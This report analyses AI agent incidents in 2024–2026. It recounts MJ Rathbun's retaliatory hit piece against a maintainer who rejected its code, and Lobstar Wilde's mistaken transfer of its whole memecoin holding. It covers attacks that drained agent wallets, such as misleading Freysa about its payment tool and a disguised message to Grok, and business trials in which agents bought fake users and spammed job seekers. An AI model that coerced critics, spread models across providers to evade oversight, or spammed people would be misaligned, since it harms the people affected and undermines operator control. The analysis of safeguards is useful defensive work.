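The OpenClaw agent MJ Rathbun became known for attacking Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had turned down its code on GitHub. It published the attack, which was about 1,100 words long, on 11 February 2026. Shambaugh knew of no earlier case in which an agent had tried to get its way by damaging someone's reputation. According to its operator, the agent had also spent some time on Moltbook early on.

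The incident is unusually well documented. The agent kept a public blog about its work, Shambaugh investigated and published his findings, and the operator eventually came forward with a statement and a copy of the agent's SOUL.md. The main gap is that nobody but the operator has been able to check the operator's messages to the agent.

### A task meant for beginners

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes his first post about the case, where he says matplotlib gets about 130 million downloads a month. He also describes a surge of poor contributions written with AI, which maintainers still have to review. Matplotlib therefore requires any new code to involve a human who understands the change.

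MJ Rathbun chose the task of substituting a faster equivalent for a function that joins columns of numbers. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts, that he had found this speed-up himself and spent longer describing and measuring it than the change would have taken. Matplotlib labels a few such tasks "good first issue" and keeps them so that new programmers can learn how to contribute.

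According to *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's own blog, the agent first replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files without testing the result. Matplotlib's automatic checks failed almost immediately, because the two functions handle some combinations of lists and tables differently. The agent then cut the change to nine replacements in four files, which passed. The post ends with the mild lesson that even simple-sounding optimisations need care.

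Shambaugh looked at the agent's profile, followed it to a website that identified it as an OpenClaw agent, and closed the request. He considered this routine.

### The attack and the apology

The agent also published a log of what it did next. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) lists the commands it used to look up Shambaugh's GitHub profile and search his past work on matplotlib. It found at least seven of his accepted changes that, like its own, made the library faster. One had produced a 25% speed-up. The agent expected 36% from its own change and used the comparison to accuse Shambaugh of hypocrisy.

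The agent then wrote the attack, published it on its website and left a comment with a link under the closed request. The link was broken, so it deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. In the comment, the agent told Shambaugh to "Judge the code, not the coder" and accused him of prejudice. It attributed his decision to ego and insecurity in the attack, where Shambaugh also found obvious factual errors.

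The agent's best argument, the 36% speed-up, was weaker than it looked. Shambaugh had already measured the speed-up when he wrote the task, so the figure may have come from him. The maintainers later decided that the gain varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, and Shambaugh says they would not have accepted the change from anyone.

The agent recorded lessons in its log, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It planned to watch for Shambaugh's response, perhaps appeal to the other maintainers, and document future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights". It does not seem to have pursued any of this very far. It published an apology within the same three-day period of activity but left the attack online. Shambaugh found no attacks on anyone else. The agent kept offering code to other projects and blogging about the results.

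*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026), a short post that reuses Shambaugh's title, compares the case with one from December 2025, when AI Village's agents sent well-known open-source developers time-wasting "acts of kindness". Willison thought MJ Rathbun's conduct was significantly worse because the agent had tried to coerce someone.

### What the operator had set up

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In a statement quoted by Shambaugh, the operator describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. MJ Rathbun's job was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The goal was open-ended because there are always more bugs to fix.

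The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and had several accounts of its own but none of the operator's. In this respect the operator was more careful than Chris Boyd or Summer Yue, whose agents could reach their real messages and email. But the isolation protected only the operator. Another passage of the statement, quoted on Hacker News, considers the cost to the people receiving the code and concludes, "At worst, maintainers can close the PR and block the account." (PR stands for pull request, GitHub's name for a proposed change.)

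That would have been roughly right if the agent could only submit code. But the operator had also told it to set up a website and blog often about its work, because reading a blog was more convenient than getting messages. The agent could therefore publish anything about anyone, and a maintainer could block its account but had no control over the blog.

The operator kept the agent going with scheduled jobs, having it create and manage its own reminders to look for mentions of itself, find new projects, copy their code, submit changes and answer comments. The agent switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. This also makes it hard to tell which company's model wrote the attack.

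The operator's messages were mostly questions such as "what code did you fix?" and replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". So MJ Rathbun, like the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, seems to have kept turning to its operator for direction. It answered maintainers by itself partly because the operator had repeatedly told it to.

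### A programming god

The table compares lines that Shambaugh quotes from OpenClaw's default SOUL.md with their counterparts in MJ Rathbun's.

| OpenClaw's default | MJ Rathbun's version |
|---|---|
| "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." | "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| Be genuinely helpful | No equivalent |
| Have opinions | Have strong opinions and stop hedging |
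| Be resourceful before asking | Work it out first, and ask only if stuck |
| The agent may update the file | The same |

MJ Rathbun's file also had a section headed "Don't stand down", with an instruction not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" the agent, and another headed "Champion Free Speech". Under "The Only Real Rule", the file prohibited being an asshole and leaking private information, and everything else was "fair game".

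Nothing in the file told the agent to hurt anyone, whereas ChaosGPT's operator had asked for destruction. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. People who want a model to misbehave usually use elaborate tricks to get past its safety training, but this was a page of plain English about a blunt, self-confident programmer. He later told Weiss, in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that he didn't think the agent had gone far outside its rails. A model given a character tends to stay in character, and the internet has many examples of proud, opinionated people lashing out when somebody rejects their work.

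It is less clear who wrote the file, since the agent could edit it. The operator could not say when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared or changed. If the agent added them after reading Moltbook, the site would deserve part of the blame. But the spelling suggests that a person wrote the free-speech section, which refers to the "1st ammendment". A language model is much less likely than a person to make that mistake, or to write "Your a scientific programming God!" The section on standing down contains no such clue. Shambaugh asked what the file had looked like at the start, and an answer would largely settle the question.

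### Whether the agent acted alone

Shambaugh gives three explanations and puts rough odds on each:

- **75%:** the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval.
- **20%:** the operator told it to attack him, or saw the attack coming and approved it.
- **5%:** there was no agent, and a human wrote the post or prompted a chatbot by hand.

These odds are his own judgement. An agent acting alone also makes for a more dramatic story, although he argues that the case is alarming whichever explanation is right.

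The 5% looks too high. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the agent's activity from GitHub. Shambaugh found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with the attack coming eight hours in. No person could have kept this up by hand. The agent's posts also read like AI text, full of dashes, bold type and short headings, whereas the operator's statement rambles, has spelling mistakes and uses curly apostrophes instead of the agent's straight ones. Shambaugh mentions an estimate that people drove 54% of Moltbook's activity, which would favour a human impostor, but that figure is far too unreliable to help much.

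The same evidence does much less to rule out that an operator ordered the attack. Shambaugh acknowledged to Weiss that the attack took up only an hour or two of the 59 hours. Somebody could have steered the agent for that part with one short message. The writing style shows that a model composed the attack, but it would have looked the same if the operator had requested it. A commenter on *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. Willison was undecided. He thought an OpenClaw agent might do something like this by itself, but that it would be trivial to prompt one into it.

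Most of the remaining evidence is the operator's own statement, in which they deny ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. One sentence reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it stands between two denials and is almost certainly missing a "not". The operator has an obvious reason to play down their role, and their claims can't be checked because they are anonymous. The agent supported the operator in a GitHub comment, writing that guidance about not arguing with maintainers had come only after the incident. But the comment is very weak evidence, because it also gives a confused account of whether a person had deployed the agent at all.

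A reader of Shambaugh's blog raised a subtler objection, that the attack differs so sharply in tone from the agent's other posts that a human was probably role-playing through it. The tone did change abruptly, from a post about array shapes one day to talk of "war" the next. But the agent had met only a failed test on the first day, while on the second a human rejected its work because it was an AI, and its file contained an instruction to push back in that situation. This sudden change in the model's input could explain the change in tone without any help from the operator.

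A profit motive is possible but not very convincing. Someone created a RATHBUN memecoin one to two hours after the story began to spread on Hacker News, but an operator who had staged the incident to sell a coin would probably have had it ready sooner. Shambaugh suspects that opportunists created the coin, much as strangers had launched GOAT.

Shambaugh also argues that a troll would not have had the agent apologise and then leave everyone else alone. This is some evidence against trolling, but the operator had by then told the agent to "act more professional", which may be why it stopped.

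His 75% seems about right. The agent was already searching GitHub, writing posts and commenting on its own pull requests every day, so the attack required no new ability or permission. But his first explanation allows for a great deal of human influence, including the possibility that the operator wrote the combative character more or less as published and that the attack was a predictable result. The agent probably chose the target and decided to retaliate, but a person had certainly given it the blog and told it to answer critics without asking first.

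The operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), so better evidence may no longer exist.

### What the attack achieved

The attack did not get the agent's code into matplotlib. The agent kept submitting changes to other projects, but Shambaugh does not name any that accepted them, and it is unclear whether any did.

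The post did more damage as an attack on Shambaugh's reputation. He informally estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. These mostly appeared where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog, and readers who had seen his account or the full GitHub discussion were less likely to agree with the agent. The post was well written, and checking its claims took far more effort than believing them.

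Shambaugh wrote on Hacker News that the affair had "completely upended" his life, though he did not expect lasting damage. By March he was calmer. He told Weiss that the attack had not bothered him personally and that he had never been afraid. He had known from the start that he was probably dealing with software, not an unhinged person who might turn up at his door. Most people would have had a harder time than Shambaugh, who had experimented with coding agents himself, removed his personal details from data brokers' files and frozen his credit reports, and who had several free hours that day to write a reply.

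The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* treats the attack as defamation, as Shambaugh did in his early posts. But he later told Weiss that it was not libellous because the untrue parts did him no serious harm. He even thought the sense of justice it expressed would have been admirable in a person rejected for belonging to a particular group.

The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the attack containing quotations from Shambaugh he had never said or written. His blog blocks AI programs from reading it, so he guessed that the journalists had asked a chatbot for quotes and that it had invented some when it could not open the page. Ars Technica took the article down and admitted that the quotations were AI-generated, and its senior AI reporter apologised and accepted responsibility. MJ Rathbun had no part in this, but a false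 version of Shambaugh's views reached a large audience within days of the attack, and some readers took the retraction to mean that the whole story was untrue.

### Who could have stopped it

The operator could have prevented the attack by requiring approval for each blog post, or by answering when the agent asked what to do. Afterwards, the agent reported that its comment on matplotlib had drawn negative reactions. The operator replied only, "you should act more professional". The attack stayed up, and the agent kept running for another six days. The operator's statement gives no reason for the delay, but Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it. The apology in the statement was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

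Shambaugh and the other maintainers had very little power over the agent. They could refuse its code and block it from their project, but it published the attack on its own site. GitHub hosted both that site and the agent's account, so GitHub could have cut off most of the agent's activity at once. The account remained active throughout those six days. When the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account because he wanted to preserve the public record.

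The companies whose models the agent used could in principle have refused to generate the post. According to Shambaugh, ChatGPT and Claude turn down such requests on their own websites. A commenter pointed out that the wording probably matters, since a model that won't write a smear may still write an emotional argument against discrimination. Each company also saw only some of the agent's work. And OpenClaw can run on models that anyone can download, in which case no company can refuse the request.

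Commenters on Shambaugh's blog report that strangers tried to stop the agent more directly, by filling its GitHub pages with prompt injections and a string of characters that makes Claude refuse to continue. The commenters believed that the string interfered with chatbots Shambaugh later asked to research his case. The string would have been a poor way to stop MJ Rathbun, because the agent's operator could switch to another company's model.

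The operator eventually stopped the agent, as Shambaugh had asked. Its GitHub activity ceased soon after the statement appeared, with a notice on its profile that it would "cease all activity indefinitely". Nobody had compelled the operator to do this, and compelling them would have been difficult. Shambaugh told Weiss that to identify the operator, someone would have to subpoena GitHub for an email address, then subpoena the email provider, and hope this led to a real name.

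## Agents that gave away or lost the money in their wallets

On 20 February 2026, Nik Pash gave an OpenClaw agent named Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 and announced that it would try to become a millionaire. Pash worked at OpenAI and had been head of AI at the coding-assistant company Cline. Two days later, the agent tried to give a stranger about $300 but sent him cryptocurrency with a paper value of at least $250,000.

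Nobody had attacked Lobstar Wilde. In three other cases between 2024 and 2026, outsiders deliberately got an agent to pay them.

### What Pash gave the agent

For weeks Pash only let the agent read, write and talk to him. He describes this as harmless but boring in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which he wrote as pashpashpash. He then gave the agent the money in SOL, an X account, web search, books and access to services for trading coins.

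Pash described the agent's goal in two ways. In his announcement on X, quoted in SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he told the agent to make no mistakes on its way to $1 million. In his later essay, he says he told it to be itself and have fun. Giving money to strangers makes little sense under the first instruction but is reasonable under the second.

Strangers soon created a memecoin called LOBSTAR, much as others had created GOAT for Truth Terminal. They gave the agent's wallet about 5% of the supply and arranged for it to receive a fee from every trade.

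After reading a book by Georges Bataille about squandering wealth, the agent began giving the LOBSTAR coin to people who begged in its replies. Each time, it picked one person, bought a few hundred dollars' worth, sent it to them and posted a condescending remark. The posts drew attention to the coin, which led to more trading and more fees.

### How it came to send everything

Pash published his explanation on 23 February, the day after the transfer, according to HODL FM. By his account, it happened in six steps:

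1. **The conversation broke.** The agent's working record contained a tool name longer than 200 characters. The company running the model rejected the whole conversation because of it, and the agent did nothing for more than six hours.
2. **Compaction failed.** OpenClaw needs a working model to summarise a conversation, so Pash's attempt to shorten this one produced the same error. The step that prompts the agent to save important facts first never ran.
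3. **Pash started a new conversation.** The agent kept its character file and notes, but it had never written down that it owned about 52 million LOBSTAR.
4. **The agent caught up.** Pash told it to read its old messages and then carry on. It relearned its routine with beggars but missed the gift of coins.
5. **A stranger asked for help.** An X user called treasure David wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, or about $320, for treatment.
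6. **The agent sent its whole stock.** It bought about $300 of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only afterwards. It took the 52 million coins for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

Summer Yue's agent had lost an instruction when its conversation got too long, whereas Lobstar Wilde lost its knowledge of the gift when its conversation crashed. The crash doesn't fully explain that loss. Pash says the knowledge existed only in the broken conversation, but he also says Lobstar Wilde read the transcripts of that conversation, which may well have mentioned the gift.

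The agent also overlooked that 52 million coins was far too many for $300. At that rate, each coin would have cost about $0.000006, roughly a thousandth of the market price. A person who had just made the purchase would probably have noticed, as would a simple program that compared the balance before and after.

Pash only restarted the agent and told it to continue. The agent chose the recipient, made the purchase and sent the coins without anyone approving the payment, so this mistake was much more autonomous than most of what hobbyists' agents have done.

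### A misplaced decimal or a stunt

An X user called Branch offered a different explanation, suggesting that the agent meant to send 52,439 coins but misread a number from the wallet software. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reports 52,439 as the intended amount. ChainCatcher reports that the agent sent 52,439,283 coins, about a thousand times as many.

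The agent sent its entire balance, which makes this theory unlikely. If it had chosen an amount and then slipped by three decimal places, the result would have matched the balance only by a remarkable coincidence. The figure of 52,439 looks like the real amount divided by a thousand, and there is no independent evidence that the agent intended to send it.

A modified version is more plausible. The agent could have misread its balance as 52,439 coins, worth between $250 and $440 at that day's prices. It could easily have taken that for a $300 purchase, which would explain why the number didn't seem absurd. However, Pash, who had access to the agent's logs, says it saw 52 million.

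The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the transfer to a misunderstood request. This is probably wrong, since the agent bought about the right amount of LOBSTAR for a request of 4 SOL. The agent's own post, in which it claimed to have been sending the man four dollars, is no more reliable.

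Some X users thought Pash had staged the incident. LOBSTAR rose 32% in a day, according to *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* (Godbole, 2026), and more trading meant more fees for the agent's wallet. One user pointed out that the recipient had sent the proceeds to another wallet that already held $50,000. A stunt would also have been cheap, because Pash had not paid for the coins.

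But an accident seems more likely than collusion. The man was begging online while holding $50,000, which doesn't necessarily make him an accomplice, and Godbole reports nothing that connects him to Pash. Pash's explanation is also specific and rather embarrassing. He was running an outdated version of OpenClaw, and he admits that he understood the risks and still made an oversight. The public ledger can't settle the question because it doesn't record the reasons for payments.

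### What the coins would really fetch

Headline figures for the loss range from $250,000 to $450,000. The crypto news site ForkLog values the coins at about $250,000 when the agent sent them and $440,000 later, while SolanaFloor puts their value when sent at $441,000. The agent mentioned "a quarter million dollars". The table compares these paper values with what the recipient received.

| Basis | Price of one LOBSTAR | 52.4 million LOBSTAR |
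|---|---|---|
| Lower estimate at the transfer | $0.0048 | $250,000 |
| Value in the transaction record the agent posted | $0.0084 | $441,788 |
| The recipient's sale | $0.0008 | $40,000 |
| Market price on 23 February | $0.0110 | $576,000 |

Treasure David sold within about fifteen minutes and got between 9% and 16% of the paper value, depending on which estimate is right. In the hypothetical sale calculated earlier, Truth Terminal's entire gift of GOAT could have fetched about 84% of its paper value, because far more money was available to buy GOAT.

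The same pool formula gives a rough estimate of the money backing LOBSTAR. Suppose there was one pool, containing SOL worth *S* dollars and an equal value of LOBSTAR. Without fees, selling coins with a paper value of *V* dollars brings in *S* × *V* ÷ (*S* + *V*) dollars.

- If *V* was $250,000, proceeds of $40,000 imply that *S* was about $48,000.
- If *V* was $441,788, they imply that *S* was about $44,000.

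On either estimate, the recipient took out more than 80% of the SOL in the pool. A single sale of this size would have cut the price by at least 97%. These figures are approximate because he may have sold in several parts while other people were trading. They still show that nobody could have sold the coins for anything close to $450,000 that afternoon.

The agent gave away tokens it could have sold for about $40,000, and it had paid for only the last $300 worth. The recipient's $40,000 came from people who had put SOL into the pool, mostly by buying LOBSTAR.

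### The original $50,000

The mistaken transfer did not include the original money, which was in SOL. Pash said the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the weekend. He did not say how much of this was in SOL rather than LOBSTAR or other coins, so part of the increase may have been paper value.

Trading fees could account for the wallet's growth from $50,000 to $300,000. SolanaFloor reports about $42 million of trading in LOBSTAR within 24 hours, and a 0.6% fee on that amount would be $252,000. The actual rate is unclear, but the agent's income evidently came from its fame. There is no sign that it made money by choosing good trades, the skill it was supposed to need to turn $50,000 into $1 million.

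The agent's post about the mistake reached 600,000 views, and Pash says the coin's total value recovered within an hour. Like HustleGPT, Lobstar Wilde earned far more from people watching the experiment than from the work it was assigned. It is unclear what happened to the money after that weekend.

Pash did not stop the agent, and it began hiring strangers for small tasks, such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial in Washington for half an hour without a phone. One man climbed a snowy peak in Utah and wrote a letter about the blue lake he imagined on the other side. The agent paid each of them about $500 in LOBSTAR and disqualified three others for faking their evidence, some with AI-generated images. Because it had money and an audience, it could get volunteers to do physical tasks in distant places.

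### Money that outsiders took

On 11 February 2026, before Pash's agent had a wallet, the crypto critic Molly White joked about Coinbase's new tool for giving any AI agent a wallet. In *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*, she told the AI that it had carefully analysed its options and found that sending her everything would bring the highest return. By then, outsiders had taken money from at least two agents, though one of them had been built for that purpose.

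**Freysa** was a public game from November 2024. Its makers told the agent never to release the money in its wallet, and players paid to send messages trying to persuade it to do so. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that the first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before. Most of the fees went into the prize. A player known as p0pular.eth won $47,316 by misleading the model about what its payment tool did. By then, 195 people had made 482 attempts, and a message cost $449.22, according to The Block's *Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans*.

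Freysa's payout is more useful as a test of a written prohibition than as an example of theft, since the players knew they would probably lose their fees. The model followed its instruction in 481 attempts and broke it in one, and that single failure was enough to lose the money because nobody could reverse the payment.

**aixbt**, an AI account that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost 55.5 ETH (the Ethereum network's currency) on 18 March 2025. The loss was worth about $106,200, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*. An attacker reportedly got into the dashboard that controlled the agent and queued two instructions to send the money.

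Early reports suggested that someone had used posts on X to persuade the bot to send the money. Its maintainer denied this in The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) and said someone had gained access to the dashboard. The maintainer has an interest in defending the agent, but the incident database gives the same explanation. If this explanation is right, a better model might not have helped much, because the orders came through the operator's own controls. The maintainer took the dashboard offline and moved the wallet keys.

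**Grok**, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, got a wallet without anyone at xAI asking for one. Bankr, a service for trading cryptocurrency through posts on X, automatically creates a wallet for any account that interacts with its bot, Bankrbot. In March 2025, a user asked Grok to name a new coin, and Grok suggested DebtReliefBot (DRB). Trading fees from the coin soon brought Grok's wallet more than $500,000, according to ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*.

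Bankr's developers then made their bot ignore Grok, because they did not think a chatbot could look after its own money. Rewriting the software later removed the block, and on 4 May 2026 Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB from Grok's wallet to an attacker. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* values the coins at $155,000 to $200,000.

The attacker first sent the wallet a membership pass that unlocked larger transfers, then used a disguised message to get Grok to post a payment instruction. Grok only wrote the text, and the money was lost because Bankrbot, a separate program, treated it as an order from the wallet's owner.

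About 80% of the money was returned. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that a group representing DRB holders called the episode theft and said the attacker had offered to return the 80% only after they obtained his personal details. The rest was still in dispute. Recovering an irreversible payment depends on the recipient's cooperation, and another thief might have hidden his identity better.

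### Which safeguards would have worked

A spending cap rejects payments above a set amount. An approved-address list limits who the agent can pay, and a second signature requires a person to confirm each payment. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* now lists a default cap of $500 per payment and $500 in any 24 hours. The table shows how that cap and the other two safeguards apply to each case.

| | Cap of $500 a day | Approved addresses | Second signature |
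|---|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde | Blocks the transfer, but allows a $300 gift | Blocks it, along with gifts to any new stranger | Works if Pash notices the amount |
| Freysa | Blocks the prize, so nobody can win | Blocks the prize unless the winner is on the list | Leaves the decision to a person, which defeats the game |
| aixbt | Limits the loss to $500 a day, if the dashboard can't change the cap | Works if the dashboard can't change the list | Works if approval takes place outside the dashboard |
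| Grok | Limits the loss to $500 a day | Blocks the transfer | Needs an owner, and nobody at xAI managed the wallet |

Of these measures, a $500 daily cap would have suited Lobstar Wilde best because it would have prevented the disaster without interfering with the agent's routine. Moving $250,000 would have taken 500 days, and Pash would presumably have noticed well before then. But the same cap could severely restrict an agent that is supposed to trade. If purchases count towards it, investing $50,000 would take 100 days.

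A cap also has to cover the coins the agent holds. The limits on agent wallets from Circle, the company behind the dollar-linked coin USDC, apply only to USDC and its euro equivalent, with a default of 100 USDC a month. Similar limits on Pash's wallet would not have applied to a transfer of LOBSTAR. Capping memecoin transfers requires valuing the coins, which is difficult when the price doubles in a day. Any sensible valuation would have put this transfer over Bankr's limit, since even the $40,000 that the recipient received was eighty times that limit.

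*Proof-Gated Signing*, a research paper from October 2026, tests wallet safeguards on a simulated agent and shows how an attacker can stay under a spending cap. In one test, the agent makes 20 to 30 exchanges with a dishonest trading pool. Each exchange returns 98.5% of a fair price, so none looks alarming by itself. If the same money went through every time, about 74% of it would remain after 20 exchanges (0.985²⁰) and about 64% after 30. A cap on each payment would allow every exchange, and a daily cap would only slow the loss.

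An approved-address list would block the dishonest pool, but it would also block honest ones that the operator hasn't added. It suits an agent that pays the same few bills every month. With such a list, Lobstar Wilde could not have hired a stranger in Utah unless Pash had first approved the stranger's wallet address.

The second signature limits the agent's autonomy the most, because a human approves every payment. Basis Desk's *Coinbase Launches Wallet MCP for AI Agent Payments* (2026), an AI-written news item, describes a November 2026 tool in which the AI prepares a transfer and the owner confirms it. An agent that finds an opportunity overnight has to wait until its owner wakes up. The owner also has to read each request, and may stop checking closely after confirming forty gifts of $300.

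These controls work only if the agent cannot change them. Freysa's prohibition was part of the text that the model read, so a player could argue against it. Circle enforces its limits outside the model and emails a code to confirm any change. This works unless the operator gives the agent access to the inbox where the code arrives, as many OpenClaw users might.

A contest in 2026 gives some evidence for putting the rules outside the model. Participants tried to make an AI payment agent send money to someone its rules did not allow, with a $5,000 prize for beating the hardest level. *APort Vault* (2026) reports 853 attacks at that level, none of which succeeded. Freysa had paid out after 482 attempts. The two contests used different agents and prizes, so the comparison is loose, but persuasion does not work on a program that checks the recipient's address.

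Keeping the balance small is the simplest protection, but it gets harder once an agent becomes famous. Pash decided to risk $50,000, but strangers then added coins worth several times as much on paper. Grok's wallet filled up without anyone at xAI adding money. An operator can regularly move the surplus to a wallet that the agent can't use. If Pash had moved the gift of LOBSTAR when it arrived, the agent could have made the same mistake and sent treasure David only about $300.

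## Trials in which agents were told to make money

Lobstar Wilde's income came from its fame, so its weekend did not test whether an agent can make money from ordinary customers. Two small companies, Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs, tested this between July and December 2026. They copied the hobbyist set-up, with real money, real accounts and an instruction to earn as much as possible, and used some of the strongest models then on sale. Across three trials, the agents ran 23 businesses that brought in a total of $825.91 in new revenue, and none of the businesses made a profit.

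Both companies have an interest in how these stories come out, because a spectacular failure brings them publicity. Andon also has a product to promote. In September it opened Pion, its platform for running businesses with AI agents, to outsiders through a waiting list, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). But both publish much better records than hobbyists usually do. Bottleneck Labs released every message and action from its August trial, and Andon lists the sales and losses of each business in its trial.

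### A day in charge of GutCheck

For 24 hours in July, Bottleneck Labs put an agent called Saul, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in charge of GutCheck, a toilet diary app for people with irritable bowel syndrome. The app was already on sale in Apple's App Store. According to Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent received a Mac mini with administrator rights, a bank account holding $250, a payment card with another $100, and a new email address. People had built the app and opened the accounts, and had arranged the App Store permissions in advance so that Apple's manual checks would not delay the agent.

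Saul started well, checking the company's cash, users and subscriptions, finding several parts of the app to improve and making some sound changes to the code. It then reasonably decided that a single day was better spent looking for customers, but the agent could not carry out this plan. It could not post on Reddit or Product Hunt, a site where developers announce new products, and login errors kept it from buying adverts from Apple or Meta.

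So the agent decided to buy users. It placed a $99.50 order with TestFi, a service that supplies people to try out apps, for 50 iPhone owners at $1.99 each. The order gave them an incentive to pay for GutCheck, so the company would in effect have been paying people to buy its app. If all 50 had arrived, they would have nearly doubled the number of users without showing that anybody wanted the app.

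Paying for the testers was harder than choosing them. The bank's system issued a virtual card without its security code. The login for the other card had expired, and Saul logged back in with the wrong email address, which opened an empty account. It tried a bank transfer through the payment company Stripe but lacked the bank password. Finally, it emailed TestFi about the problem and, after three hours of correspondence, persuaded the company to accept a transfer by another route. The 24 hours ran out just as TestFi was about to send GutCheck to the testers.

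GutCheck gained five users that day, from 61 to 66, and no new revenue. In the last 12 hours the agent changed the price six times. It began with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year and ended by making the app free, giving up revenue to attract more downloads. It lost three hours when Chrome used up the computer's memory and the machine restarted. Bottleneck Labs found no sign in the record that the agent had noticed the problem.

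Saul sent many emails to people who had signed up to test early versions of the app. It also asked Jeffrey Roberts, founder of the patient forum ibspatient.org, for permission to promote GutCheck there. Roberts agreed within a few hours, but a check for human visitors then blocked Saul from posting. Saul asked Roberts to post the message himself, and he agreed.

### How a $99.50 purchase became a $447 loss

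The money in Saul's accounts fell by $99.50, from $350 to $250.50, which is exactly the price of the testers. The headline loss of $447 is $347.50 larger, most likely because it includes the cost of running the model.

The bill for Saul was only a fifth of what the input alone would have cost at full price. Saul's 1,129 tool requests came with 320.7 million tokens of input, or about 284,000 per request, compared with at most 8,000 for a step of AutoGPT in 2023. At the launch price that Willison (2026) quotes for GPT-5.6 Sol, $5 per million input tokens, that input would have cost about $1,600. AI companies usually charge much less for text they have just processed, and such a discount would explain the lower bill.

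Computing cost more than everything the agent bought, whichever figure one uses. In HustleGPT, purchases cost more than computing, because the model's advice cost almost nothing.

### What the prompt rewarded

Bottleneck Labs summarises the July prompt as an instruction to grow the business as much as possible, immediately. The journalist 褚 (2026) gives a Chinese version of the full text in *GPT-5.6当老板*, and it is much harsher. The agent was told that this was the company's final review, and that unless revenue and user numbers rose significantly within 24 hours, the company would close permanently and its assets would be sold. Neither money left in the bank nor results after the deadline would count.

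According to 褚, readers objected that these rules rewarded cheating. Some compared the rules to an office budget that shrinks next year unless the department spends all of it this year. If unspent money is worthless and the company may not exist tomorrow, buying testers is a sensible way to raise the user count. Other readers replied that pressure doesn't justify deception and that the agent could have said it was unable to meet the target.

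The prompt explains the rush and the spending fairly well, but it contained no mention of fake demand, which Saul came up with by itself. A second run with a calmer prompt would have helped separate the model's habits from the effects of the threat, but the July trial was a single run. The trial is still relevant to hobbyists because HustleGPT's prompt also created pressure for quick results.

The trial is weak evidence about business ability because few human founders could find paying customers for a toilet diary in a day, even with working bank cards. Some readers called the trial an advert rather than an experiment. They also noted that nobody had limited how many emails the agent could send or required approval for a price change, and either measure would have been easy to add.

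### Seven agents and 2,797 emails

Bottleneck Labs tried again in August with a longer run, more models and better tools for getting past website checks. It published the results on 5 September. Each of seven agents got 72 hours, $300, a Mac mini, an email address and a Stripe account for taking payments. This time the agents had to invent their own businesses. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gives the goal as "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

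The agents made nothing, apart from $5 that the agent running Grok 4.5 paid itself. Together they spent about $360 of their $2,100 and used another $2,800 of computing. They sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors, none of whom became a user. Their paid adverts were shown only 76 times. With so few visitors, the trial provides very little evidence about whether the agents' products were any good.

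Most of the agents chose to pause their work for the majority of the 72-hour trial. One, running a model called Muse, paused for more than 40 hours without a break. An agent waiting for replies to its emails has some reason to pause, but 40 hours is more than half the trial. The trial's length therefore overstates how much effort went into these businesses.

Grok's agent was far busier. It chose to sell CV rewrites because people would pay for them at once, and called the service ApplyBoost. It took 373 email addresses from a Hacker News thread for job seekers and emailed each person an offer of a free CV check and a paid rewrite. In all, it collected about 780 addresses this way. One job seeker complained publicly of getting about three messages a day. The job seekers had posted their addresses hoping to hear from employers, so the emails were particularly unwelcome.

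GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind Saul, first offered to repair a company's web page within 48 hours. It sent 20 messages, got no replies and then tried paying for exposure.

### From blocked email to invoices

The agent running Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 took a series of small steps that led to the most alarming act in the trial. Its business, CodeProbe, checked the quality of code published on GitHub. The agent emailed several free reports to the owners of the code to try to sell them a more thorough audit. At least one developer liked the service and recommended it on X in exchange for a free audit.

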